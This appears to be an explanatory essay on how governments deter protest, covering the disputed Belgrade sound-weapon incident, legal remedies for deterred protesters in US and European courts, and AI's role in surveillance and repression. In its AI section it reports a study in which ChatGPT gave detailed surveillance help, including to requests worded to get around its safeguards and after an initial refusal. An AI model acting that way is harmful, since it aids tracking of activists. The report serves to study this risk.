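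Neither country keeps a national count of how often police use acoustic devices, and the Home Office's categories of force don't include them. But in California, a 2021 law requires police to get an elected body's approval for their policy on such equipment, and to report each year on how they used it and what complaints they received. They must report even if nobody was hurt, though a protester may not be able to learn from an annual summary what happened on a particular evening.

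### Belgrade, 15 March 2025

A dispute in Serbia shows what can happen when people report a weapon that left no agreed trace. On 15 March 2025, between 275,000 and 325,000 people gathered in Belgrade to protest against the government. They held 15 minutes of silence, one for each person killed when a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad the previous November. Shortly before the silence ended, the crowd in Kralja Milana Street suddenly split and rushed to both sides, and people fell over one another. Many described a sound like a jet or a vehicle speeding towards them, though no vehicle came.

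The government denied using a sound weapon. Four days later Marinika Tepić, an opposition MP, published a document in which the interior ministry asked to buy seven large LRAD 450XL acoustic devices and nine smaller ones. She also published a photograph of a police vehicle outside parliament with what appeared to be one of the large devices on it. An unnamed police officer told the newspaper *Danas* that the photograph was genuine and that police had placed several devices around the city in case they needed them. Officials acknowledged that the police owned such devices, and in April the interior minister, Ivica Dačić, had them shown to journalists. Officials continued to deny that anyone had used one on the crowd.

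Activists asked Earshot, an organisation that investigates sound evidence, to look into the case. *Zvučni napad na tiho odavanje počasti* (Abu Hamdan, Cervi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Earshot analysed 19 videos, interviewed 15 witnesses and reviewed 3,244 written statements that Serbian civil society groups had collected in the four days after the protest. In 72 per cent of the statements, people described a physical sensation as well as a sound, and in 59 per cent they compared the sound to a vehicle or machine.

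Earshot's interviewers played the witnesses samples from a library of 26 sounds. All 15 recognised the same three as similar to what they had experienced: a jet combined with an accelerating engine, white noise, and a very low tone that reproduced the physical sensation. They rejected fireworks and the sound of a stampede. Earshot concluded that someone had very probably aimed a directional acoustic weapon at the crowd.

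The striking agreement among witnesses is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. People who had felt something strange were more likely to fill in the questionnaire, and talk of a sound weapon had already spread by then. Earshot also chose its library of sounds from the written statements, so the matches don't independently confirm those statements. None of the witnesses recognised the sirens or pure tones that acoustic devices typically emit. Earshot had first suspected a different device, a vortex cannon, which fires rings of air, but dropped the idea after the interviews.

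The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a recording of a sound weapon. Earshot found faint, unidentified noises on some videos but could not attribute them to a weapon. Abu Hamdan and colleagues argue that a narrow beam could have missed the phones. By their calculation, an LRAD 450XL would produce 103 decibels at 160 metres in the centre of its beam, but only 75 decibels at 12 degrees off centre and 60 decibels at 18 degrees. The crowd's own noise reached about 80 decibels as people ran, which would mask the sound at both of those angles.

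Kralja Milana is only 20 metres wide, which makes this explanation less convincing. If the beam pointed straight down the middle, a phone at the edge of the street would be 10 metres from the centre line. At 160 metres from the device, that is an angle of less than 4 degrees, well inside the beam. Only phones within about 47 metres of the device could be more than 12 degrees off. The angles would differ if the device stood to one side or swept across the street, and bodies and phone software can both weaken a recorded sound. But Earshot's argument that the missing sound may point to such a device is weak.

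### The Russian report and the European Court

Serbia's government relied on a report by Russia's security service, the FSB, published by Serbia's intelligence agency, the BIA. The FSB said that fireworks near an ambulance had set off the disorder. It also said that people had moved along about 600 metres of the street, and that only coordination by the organisers, not brief use of a special device, could have caused this.

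The argument about distance is weak. By the distance rule, a device that produces 145 decibels at one metre would still produce about 83 decibels at the far end of a 1.3-kilometre street, if nothing blocked the sound. That is far below the level that causes pain, but it could badly frighten people who had been standing in near silence. Earshot and the FSB also each had ties to one side, since Earshot worked with CRTA, a Serbian civil society group, and the FSB serves a government friendly to the one under suspicion.

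In April 2025, 47 people asked the European Court of Human Rights for an interim measure, a temporary order the Court can make before it decides a case. They wanted Serbia to prevent the use of sonic weapons, not prosecute people for discussing 15 March, and investigate effectively (European Court of Human Rights, *Interim measure granted concerning Serbia*, 2025). On 30 April the Court announced an order against using sound devices for crowd control. It took no position on whether anyone had used one in March, and it noted that Serbian law already prohibited such use (Leblanc, *European Court of Human Rights announces interim measure*, 2025).

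### Investigating the witnesses

A year after the protest, the authorities had still not explained what caused people's symptoms, according to Cvetković's *Godinu dana bez odgovora*. In June 2026 the Higher Public Prosecutor's Office in Belgrade said it was investigating whether students at a January 2025 meeting had planned a "simulation" of a sound weapon, as Radio Slobodna Evropa reported in *Tužilaštvo u Beogradu istražuje da li su za slučaj 'zvučnog topa' odgovorni*. Police searches and interviews followed. Miloš Blanuša, who had been in the crowd, told Gočanin in *Pretresi, informativni razgovori i zahvaljivanje Rusiji prate novu istragu o 'zvučnom topu'* that the authorities were questioning the victims instead of pursuing the culprit.

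On 13 September the prosecutors announced that nobody had used an acoustic device and that they had no grounds for criminal proceedings over one. They blamed a chain reaction, described in *Тужилаштво* (2026), a report of their statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија. In their account, protest marshals outside parliament activated a "withdrawal protocol", and marshals further along took off their vests and ran towards the buildings. People who saw them run did the same, and the movement spread in both directions. The prosecutors also said they would prosecute anyone who had deliberately spread false information about a weapon. Vladica Ilić of the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights dismissed their analysis as paper with no stamp or signature, in *Analiza VJT o zvučnom topu bez pečata i potpisa* (2026).

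False alarms can cause panics. In November 2017 people fled through Oxford Street in London, and some reported gunshots, but police found no evidence of any. A chain reaction could explain how the movement spread in Belgrade, and hundreds of running feet could sound like something approaching, but this explains less well why people said the sound came first. Nenad Stefanović, the head of the Belgrade office, also maintains that someone added the strange sound to recordings afterwards, according to *"Zvučni top" i dalje odjekuje, ali sada među tužiocima* (2026). Doctored clips might have influenced what people later remembered, but they can't have made the crowd run.

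Synchronised videos might help to settle this. Sound travels the length of the street in about four seconds, so people hearing the same blast would react almost together. A reaction that spread from person to person would take much longer. Records of where each police device was that evening, and testimony from its crew, would be better evidence.

Vučić's party lost power in the election of 25 October 2026, before the evidence in the case had changed. Two weeks later, a commission of the Supreme Public Prosecutor's Office found "numerous failings" in the Belgrade inquiry that it could not attribute to legal error alone, as the BBC reported in *'Brojni propusti' u istrazi slučaja 'zvučni top', traži se razrešenje beogradskog tužioca* (2026). The commission said that prosecutors had decided in advance that nobody used a device. It also found that they had asked the BIA to run checks on 154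 people who spoke of its use, according to *Šta je Komisija otkrila o "zvučnom topu"* (2026). Oslobođenje's *Detalji afere zvučni top* (2026) reported that the commission wanted disciplinary proceedings against the prosecutors.

Stefanović rejected the criticism, and the prosecutors on the case called the commission's conclusion biased and legally unfounded, according to Sputnik Србија's *Тужиоци одговорили Комисији ВЈТ* (2026). The commission's report is a serious reason to distrust the September finding, but it isn't evidence that police used a weapon, because a biased investigation can still reach a correct conclusion.

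By 23 November the European Court had sent the applicants' case to the Serbian government for its response. Civil society groups were asking the Supreme Public Prosecutor's Office to announce whether the criminal case would continue, and wanted the organised crime prosecutor to take it over (*Organizacije civilnog društva traže da Tužilaštvo za organizovani kriminal preuzme slučaj*, 2026). The public evidence so far shows that police owned acoustic devices and strongly suggests that they had at least one near the crowd, but it doesn't show that anyone switched one on.

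### Whether, who and with what effect

People in Belgrade knew that something had frightened them, but not whether anyone had done it on purpose. With other methods, such as slowing internet connections or searching recorded footage, people may not notice anything. In the United States, people who suspect they are on a secret watchlist can struggle to confirm it. The records that could answer these questions usually belong to the government or a company working for it.

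Complete network shutdowns are an exception because researchers abroad can see a country's addresses disappear from the internet within minutes, even if the government denies it. A shutdown confined to a few phone masts is much harder to detect from outside.

Investigators can know what was done without knowing who did it. If a recording proved that a sound device had caused the Belgrade panic, they would still have to find out whose device it was and who gave the order. Several bodies can also share responsibility, as the police and the banks did when Canada froze protesters' accounts. A false message from an anonymous account may come from a government, a political party or a teenage prankster. An automatic log of who gave each command would help, but only if someone outside the organisation could inspect it.

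Even when a government openly admits what it did, protesters may be unable to prove the effect. Suppose a movement has 15,000 supporters, and 5,000 of them normally miss any given march. Police announce that they will use facial recognition, and this time 6,000 stay away. If nothing else changed and the announcement provoked nobody into coming, it deterred 1,000 people. But nobody can tell which of the 6,000 absentees they were, so the chance that the announcement deterred a particular absentee is only 1 in 6.

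In general, if *a* people would have stayed away anyway and *b* people actually did, the chance for each absentee is

(b − a) / b

This exceeds one-half only if *b* is more than twice *a*. A court that asks whether the cameras more likely than not kept a particular person at home could therefore reject all 6,000 claims, although 1,000 are true. The turnout figures alone can't show which 1,000 people those are. Each would need individual evidence, such as a message they sent a friend that morning to explain that they had decided not to go because of the cameras.

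## Remedies for people who were deterred but not injured

Suppose an officer breaks a marcher's arm with a baton, and another supporter of the same cause stays home because police have announced that they will identify everyone who comes. Both lost the chance to protest, and both may have a valid claim that the police violated their rights.

If people who were deterred from protesting sue the state and win, a court can order it to pay damages. The court can also order officials to delete data, or issue an injunction, which requires them to do something or stop doing it. It can also make a declaration, a formal ruling that the state acted unlawfully.

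| Remedy | Marcher with a broken arm | Supporter who stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Medical bills, lost wages and pain | Often nothing, or a token sum |
| Injunction | Only if police are likely to hurt him again | Only if she faces a specific, continuing threat |
| Deletion of data | Of little use | Valuable, if she can show that police hold data on her |
| Declaration | A useful addition to damages | Often the most she can realistically win |

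American claimants also need standing for each remedy they seek. Standing means a personal, concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and put him in a chokehold that damaged his larynx. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but not for an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that police were likely to choke him again.

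Even a serious injury doesn't entitle someone to protection in future. This is a bigger problem for a supporter who stayed at home, because she has no medical bills and mainly wants to attend the next march safely.

### Fear of surveillance in American courts

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), Arlo Tatum and other activists challenged the US Army's collection of information about civilian protest. Army agents took much of it from newspapers and public meetings. The activists argued that the programme's existence alone deterred people from speaking. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that they could not sue over a "subjective 'chill'" without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. One of the five, William Rehnquist, had defended the programme to Congress as a government lawyer. If he had recused himself, a tie would have left in place a lower court's ruling for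 the activists.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made such cases harder to bring. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Court held, again by five to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and the claimants couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. It added that people can't give themselves standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. By that reasoning, a protester who buys a second phone to avoid tracking can't claim its price as an injury.

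Proof that surveillance happened can change whether a court will hear a challenge to it. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the ACLU challenge the bulk collection of phone records because a court order leaked by Edward Snowden covered the ACLU's phone company.

Being named in a file may still not be enough to claim damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because there was no evidence that the label had left the agency's files. A protester whom police have privately labelled an extremist could face the same objection until the label causes her concrete harm.

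### Laws that require an injury

The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 bars prisoners from suing in federal court over mental or emotional injury suffered in custody unless they first show a physical injury. In 2013 Congress amended the law to let them show a sexual act instead. The rule also covers people in jail awaiting trial, so it could apply to protesters who sue while they are still in jail.

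A physical injury can be too minor to support a legal claim. In *Siglar v. Hightower* (1997), a federal appeals court dismissed the claim of a prisoner whose ear was bruised and sore for three days after a guard twisted it.

Congress wanted fewer frivolous lawsuits, and a physical injury is harder to fake than distress. But under this rule, a guard who terrifies a prisoner for weeks may owe nothing for the terror unless he also causes a physical injury, such as a broken finger, which gives guards an incentive to use methods that don't injure prisoners physically.

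Most courts read the Act as a limit on compensation, so prisoners can still seek an injunction. Some courts treat the loss of a First Amendment right as an injury in itself, separate from any distress, and allow compensation for it, while others apply the limit to it. The first view is also better for deterred protesters, because it lets them claim for the lost right and not only for distress.

People outside prison face a similar limit under the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that people can recover damages under the Act only for financial loss. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, therefore got nothing for his distress after one federal agency told another that he had HIV.

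### A dollar for a violated right

Nominal damages are a partial remedy in which a court awards a token sum, often one dollar, for a violation that caused no measurable loss. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), officials at a public college in Georgia had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from handing out religious literature. The college then changed its policy and argued that the case was over. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that his claim for nominal damages allowed the case to continue.

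A government therefore can't always escape a ruling by changing its policy. But under *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992), someone who wins only a dollar in nominal damages may recover no legal fees. The claimant must also show a completed violation. It is much easier to prove that officials confronted someone in person, as they did Uzuegbunam, than that an announcement kept someone at home.

People deterred by federal agents usually can't recover even a dollar in damages. The Supreme Court ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't sue individual federal agents for damages over First Amendment retaliation, and the federal government is immune from such claims. Someone whose arm is broken by a federal agent can often sue the government for battery under a separate statute, but someone who is only frightened away can usually ask only for an injunction, a declaration or deletion of records. If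 a city police officer had made the threat instead, that person could seek damages from the officer.

### Nicole Cleland's travel status

These limits matter in several American lawsuits from 2026 by people who film or follow immigration agents. Most were observing arrests rather than marching, but they rely on the same First Amendment protections as protesters.

On 10 January 2026 Nicole Cleland, a payments director at Target, was tracking federal agents near Minneapolis with a neighbourhood group. By her account, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Woman Says Anti-ICE Activity Cost Global Entry Credentials* (2026), a Border Patrol agent addressed her by name and said he had facial recognition and was recording with a body camera. Three days later she lost her membership of Global Entry, which lets pre-approved travellers through US border control faster. Government Executive's *Suit alleges DHS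 targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (2026) reported that she then stopped observing agents for fear of further retaliation.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs Global Entry, told Government Executive that it doesn't revoke people's memberships for exercising their First Amendment rights. It said that it may revoke a membership when someone can't show that they are a low-risk traveller, that people can ask for a review, and that losing Global Entry doesn't stop anyone from travelling.

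The small size of Cleland's loss hardly matters for standing. Unlike Tatum, she lost a specific benefit, which the government took away on a known date. Her fear is harder to attribute to surveillance alone, because federal agents shot and killed two observers in Minneapolis that month.

She also has to show why she lost her membership, and her main evidence is the timing. Two other observers tell similar stories. In the Los Angeles Times' *DHS surveilled peaceful protesters and then yanked their Global Entry* (2026), Anna Walker says agents boxed in her car in San Diego and filmed her face and number plate, and she learned five days later that she had lost her membership. Michael Khalili of Minneapolis lost his a day after agents stopped him.

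Suppose that one member in 1,000 loses Global Entry in a normal year, and that 10,000 members each had one encounter with agents. The number who would lose it within five days by coincidence is about

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 5/365 = 0.14

These inputs are guesses, but three losses would be surprising even if the true figure were several times higher. The encounters probably led to the revocations. That doesn't establish the motive, because an agent may have reported each observer for interfering with an operation, and CBP may have acted on the report. If the observers kept a safe distance, as they say, the reports would have been wrong, but a judge would still have to decide whether they were retaliation or a mistake.

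### The database in Maine

In Maine, agents made explicit threats, but at first nobody could show that the threats had any consequence. On 21 January 2026 Elinor Hilton was filming an arrest in a shop car park in South Portland. An agent told her that if she kept coming to such events she would be on a "domestic terrorist watchlist", and that agents would come to her house that night. Two days later Colleen Fagan asked a masked agent why he was taking her information. He replied, "Cause we have a nice little database", and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist.

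*A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Hilton slept elsewhere that night and later stopped using her own car to observe. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE and the Border Patrol, said it ran no database of domestic terrorists. Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, told Congress that no database was tracking US citizens. In their lawsuit, filed on 23 February, the women argued that if these denials were true, agents were lying about a database to intimidate people.

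They asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction. The government replied that the agents had violated department policy by making "empty threats", that searches of its databases had found neither woman, and that supervisors had reminded agents of the rules.

Judge John Woodcock refused the request on 23 March. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that he wasn't condoning what the videos showed, but that the women had not proved that the database existed or that DHS had an unofficial policy of retaliation. He noticed that the government had carefully avoided denying that it had any such database, saying only that these two women weren't in one, but the women still had the burden of proof.

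The women also lacked standing to seek the order, because two past encounters didn't show that agents were likely to threaten them again. Their lawyer told Woodcock that they had since passed up chances to observe, but had submitted no evidence of it. Woodcock contrasted their two statements with the nearly 50 that journalists, observers and protesters had submitted in Los Angeles.

Woodcock also found the proposed order too vague. Agents would have to guess which data they could lawfully collect, and nobody had explained how they would recognise the two women in order to comply with a ban on identifying them. Limits on weapons are easier to define. In February, in *Dickinson v. Trump*, a judge in Oregon had barred agents for 14 days from using chemical or projectile munitions unless the target posed an imminent physical threat.

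Carlyn Williams and Polyxenia Pantos, a married couple, joined the Maine case in April. On 20 January, Pantos had observed agents from a car that Williams owned. That afternoon, according to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), someone from DHS phoned Williams and warned that Pantos might be put on a domestic terrorism watchlist. Border officers later detained them both as they returned from Canada.

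By October the observers had obtained internal messages and questioned agents under oath. Based on this evidence, their lawyers say in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) that the agent who phoned Williams had created a record on her in an investigative database, which led to the border stops, and had tried but failed to create one on Hilton. They also say agents led observers to the observers' homes to show that the agents knew the addresses. When one team reported what it was doing, the operation's command centre answered, "Take em home." An official witness testified that agents who do this are acting within their role.

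This account comes from one side and is partly redacted, but it relies on the government's own messages and testimony, which are much better evidence than the observers' impressions. If it is accurate, the government could truthfully say in March that Hilton and Fagan were not in a database, but it could not truthfully say that the threats were empty.

The new request is also narrower. It asks the court to have Williams's records archived so that they no longer flag her, and to stop officials from using data against the four if they collected it because of protected activity. It also asks the court to ban two practices, the watchlist threats and leading observers to their own homes. On 23 November, ten months after the encounters, Protect Democracy's case page, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), still listed no ruling on the request.

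Suing also exposed the observers to more scrutiny. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* shows that government lawyers questioned them under oath and fought for documents that the observers wanted to withhold on First Amendment grounds. A magistrate judge temporarily sealed a list of chat participants attached to one government filing. A lawsuit can also delay deletion because both sides must preserve evidence, which was part of the reason agents still had pictures of Hilton and Fagan on their phones in March.

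### Two national lawsuits

Cleland, Walker and a third observer, Jacquelyn Ivey, joined the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in suing DHS in San Diego on 24 July. They allege a secret policy of collecting information on people engaged in protected activity, according to EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration's Secret Tracking of People*. They rely on the First Amendment, a privacy law and the rules for how agencies make policy. DHS adopted a policy on facial recognition in 2023 and removed it from its website in early 2025. The plaintiffs argue that DHS in effect changed its policy without following the required process. This argument doesn't depend on any agent's motive, but they still have to show that the change harmed them.

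On 10 September, Khalili and Common Cause, a nonprofit that promotes political participation, filed a broader suit in Washington, DC. It names the Justice Department and the FBI as well as DHS, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Constitutional Observers Against Federal Retaliation*. Khalili had asked the state for a log of police searches of his driving records. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* reported two searches before he began observing and 55 from March 2026. The log is strong evidence that police took an interest in him, but the count alone doesn't show why.

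Khalili gave up observing for several reasons. A state trooper had threatened him with a harassment charge, prosecutors had charged 15 other Minnesota activists with conspiracy, and his wife feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children. A court may find it hard to determine how much surveillance contributed to his decision. CBP also restored his Global Entry after a journalist asked about it, so the government can argue that this part of his claim is moot. The Supreme Court limited such arguments in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The FBI had taken a man off its no-fly list, and the government promised not to put him back for the same reasons as before. The Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't relist him for similar conduct.

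Some claimants accept a government promise instead of pursuing a ruling. Officials turned Amanda McGonigle away from a vice-presidential event in Maine over her social media posts. She dropped her lawsuit in October after the government stated in court documents that it would not exclude people over protected speech, according to the ACLU's *Government Recognizes CatsOnACouch Creator's Right to Attend Public Events* (2026). She got a quick result, but a promise protects other people less than a ruling would.

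Four observers in Memphis have asked for an injunction and the deletion of retaliatory records. Their case, *Demster v. Blanche*, also challenges a Tennessee law that makes it a crime to approach within 25 feet of a working officer after a warning (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

### European victims who can't prove they were watched

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to hear people who don't know whether anyone is watching them. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that allowed secret phone tapping, although they had no evidence that anyone had tapped their phones. The Court accepted that they could claim to be victims, because otherwise a state could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret, but it found that the law had enough safeguards.

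*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) set a test for who can challenge a secret surveillance law. The law must be capable of affecting the applicant, either because it targets a group they belong to or because it covers everyone who uses a service. Applicants don't have to show any personal risk unless their country offers an effective way to complain about secret surveillance, in which case they must show that their situation puts them potentially at risk. Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, won because Russian law gave the security services direct access to mobile phone calls, with too few safeguards.

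The supporters in *Clapper* would have had a much better chance under this test, but it applies only to secret measures. Someone who stays away from openly announced cameras has to show that the cameras directly affect her, because the Court doesn't hear complaints on behalf of the public at large.

Applicants who win at the European Court of Human Rights may receive little money. The Convention provides for compensation only where necessary, and the Court often decides that its finding of a violation is enough. It did so in Zakharov's case, awarding him €40,000 for legal costs and nothing for the violation itself. The Court awarded €9,800 for non-financial harm to Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police arrested and fined after identifying him from pictures. The *Tsaava* applicants who could prove financial loss received several times that amount for the loss alone.

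The case for small awards is that a ruling obliges the state to fix its law, which can protect millions of people. Ed Bridges won only a declaration against South Wales Police over their facial recognition cameras, but the force had to write tighter rules before it used them again. A ruling protects people only if the state complies with it. Russia left the Convention in 2022 and refuses to carry out newer judgments, including Glukhin's.

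EU data protection law offers more help with deletion, since police must erase data they hold unlawfully. It also allows compensation for non-financial harm. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such harm does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can qualify. Those rulings concerned the general data protection rules rather than the separate rules for police, and claimants must still prove they suffered the harm.

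### Who can sue for a protest that never formed

If a threat or a false rumour stops a march from forming, the organiser has the best claim. She can show the notice she gave the authorities, the booking for a stage and messages from people who planned to come. But a spontaneous protest may have no organiser, and an organiser who is frightened may not want her name on a lawsuit.

Other people who were deterred have to prove that they would have gone to the protest and that enough others would have joined them. In Granovetter's threshold model, most people stay at home only because someone else did. An American judge could well decide that their loss depends too much on other people's choices.

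An association can sometimes sue over a loss of its own. In the 1980s immigration agents secretly recorded services at churches in Arizona that sheltered refugees. In *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court let the churches sue because they said members had stopped coming and donations had fallen. American associations can also sue on behalf of members who could have sued on their own, as Common Cause is doing for seven observers in three states. They usually can't collect damages for those members, and a court may ask who the members are, which frightened people want to keep private. In Europe an association normally has to be a victim itself. The Strasbourg court relaxed this rule for climate cases in 2024 but stressed that they were special.

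A class action lets a few people sue for everyone in the same position. The proposed class in Maine consists of people whose personal data the government collects because they peacefully observe or record immigration operations. One injunction could protect them all, including those who are afraid to come forward. But only the government knows whose data it has and why, so proving who belongs to the class is hard.

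Damages for a class are harder still. If an announcement deterred 1,000 of 6,000 absent supporters and nobody can tell which, a court could award all 6,000 a sixth of the loss each. If the lost march is valued at €300, each absentee would get €50 and the state would pay €300,000, which equals the total loss of the 1,000 who were deterred. But those 1,000 would each get €250 too little, and the other 5,000 would be compensated for a loss they did not suffer. The method also needs a reliable estimate of how many people the announcement deterred, which turnout figures seldom provide.

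A regulator, such as a data protection authority, can avoid some of these problems by inspecting records without waiting for a victim to complain. But it may be unable to compensate anyone, and a government can weaken it. Common Cause argues in its lawsuit that DHS dismantled its own civil rights office, according to Michigan Public.

Courts could also shift the burden of proof to the government. American retaliation law already does this in part. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), once a claimant shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for an official's action, the government must prove it would have done the same anyway. But that is hard to show without access to the government's files. A stronger rule would shift the burden as soon as a claimant proved that an official had threatened to record them. In Maine, DHS would then have had to disclose in March what its databases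 contained, rather than leaving the observers to find out.

The drawback is that an innocent agency may be unable to prove that a record doesn't exist, or may have to reveal a genuine investigation to do so. People who stayed at home because they were busy could also falsely claim that they were deterred. Both risks are easier to accept when the claimant wants a declaration or the deletion of data rather than money, because mistakenly ordering the state to delete a protester's photograph usually does it very little harm.

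## What AI changes in public order, and the rules on its use

Governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials used to do. AI is software that learns from data to recognise faces, read text or make predictions. It could change how governments respond to protest in four ways. Surveillance could become cheap enough to cover everyone, and governments could act before a protest forms. They could also tailor messages and penalties to each person, and rely on fewer officials who might refuse an order.

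### Cheaper, earlier and more personal

Suppose the government of a country of 10 million people wanted officials to spend five minutes a day reading each person's messages. That would take about 833,000 hours a day, or 104,000 full-time readers. If software read the messages first and flagged one person in 10,000, about ten officials could check the 1,000 people flagged each day.

This saving depends on the government already having access to the messages and on how many mistakes it will accept. If 100 people in the country are organising a protest and the software picks out 1,000, at least 900 of them are not organisers. A government that mainly wants to frighten its critics may accept that many mistakes.

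Moscow shows how surveillance can lead police to act before a protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Sfera, which Moscow introduced so that metro passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022, police had detained 141 residents identified through Sfera for taking part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them shortly before large holidays, when no protest was yet planned. Arrests still involve force, but these took place away from any crowd that could have filmed them.

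Acting early also avoids some legal checks. Police who want to disperse a crowd are supposed to point to serious disruption or an imminent threat, but before a protest starts, there is no such evidence either way.

The evidence is weakest for personalised messages and penalties. In the hypothetical march, everyone received the same text. With AI, the sender could instead write to a foreign student about visa conditions and to a nurse about her professional licence. Recipients who compared phones would find it harder to show that the messages were part of one operation. But personalisation matters only if personalised threats work better than general ones, and there is little public evidence of how protesters react to them.

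Small organisations may also find surveillance tools easier to build. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested the public version of ChatGPT with 110 surveillance-related requests between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain requests and 40 of 55 requests worded to get around its safeguards. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave detailed help.

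The requests were not a representative sample, and some could have had ordinary uses, so these figures are not general rates of compliance. They also do not show that the help was good enough to build a working system. A national police force can hire engineers, so access to a chatbot probably matters more for a small police force or a private group that wants to track activists.

### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

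The best evidence on whether police AI reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. It identifies around 28,000 of these as contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software.

Local agencies bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because places with more unrest buy more of it and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes unrest.

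The economists used the weather to get around this problem. They predicted when each prefecture (a city and the area around it) was likely to have unrest, using 18 weather measures and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether weather that favors unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more police AI.

| One standard deviation more of | Effect of unrest-prone weather on unrest |
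|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by security agencies | About a quarter smaller |
| Facial recognition and cameras together | At least half smaller |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | No clear change |

If a spell of such weather normally brought four extra episodes of unrest, a place with one standard deviation more police AI would have about three. Other public bodies' AI had no clear effect, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to some local governments being richer or better run.

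The estimate for police AI alone is imprecise, though, with a published margin of error ranging from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Agencies also chose how much AI to buy, so places that bought more may have differed in ways the economists didn't measure. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, but the results were similar for each type. The study doesn't show how many people were afraid to protest and how many were stopped by police. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

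### A model of stopping protest early

If governments use technology to stop protests early, counts of violence at protests become misleading. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) studies early suppression with a mathematical model in which an authoritarian government and an opposition group each anticipate what the other will do. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression (stopping opponents before they can organise), and the opposition chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising.

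S(*r*) is the chance that the government stops the opposition in advance. G(*p*) is the chance that an opposition it fails to stop will bring it down. The overall chance that the government falls is therefore

[1 − S(*r*)] × G(*p*)

Better technology makes both sides' efforts easier. In the model, this always leads to more preventive repression, even when the technology helps only the opposition. The government can carry out more of it, and if technology strengthens the opposition, the government also has more to fear. The opposition may do less, but only in response to the increased repression.

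New technology doesn't always make the government safer. Suppose it raises S from 0.5 to 0.8 and G from 0.2 to 0.4. The government's chance of falling drops from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. Someone who studied only the movements that organised would see their success rate double and might wrongly conclude that the technology had weakened the government. But if G rose to 0.6 instead, the government's chance of falling would increase from 10 per cent to 12 per cent.

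Dragu and Lupu point out that if fewer protesters are shot, the reason may be that fewer people are protesting. Human rights groups that count deaths and injuries could then report progress in a country where protest has become almost impossible.

The model leaves out backfire because it assumes that more repression always makes the opposition less willing to organise. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the record crowd at Budapest Pride in 2025. The model also leaves out elections and courts that could limit repression, so its results apply less well to democracies. It covers digital technology in general, not AI in particular.

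Dragu and Lupu warn in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) that governments can be slower than activists to learn a new tool but then put far more resources into it. Activists' early success with a technology is therefore weak evidence about its long-term effect.

### Officials who might refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over their governments without any sudden AI takeover. The part of their argument that bears on protest has five steps:

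1. Governments need people to pay taxes, run public services and enforce orders.
2. This need restrains governments, because soldiers and police can refuse orders and the public can revolt.
3. AI can replace many of these people and help the state to detect and stop unrest.
4. Governments have strong reasons to use AI in this way, including competition with other states, lower costs and tighter control over their own staff.
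5. Governments will therefore have less reason to respond to the public, and protest will become less effective.

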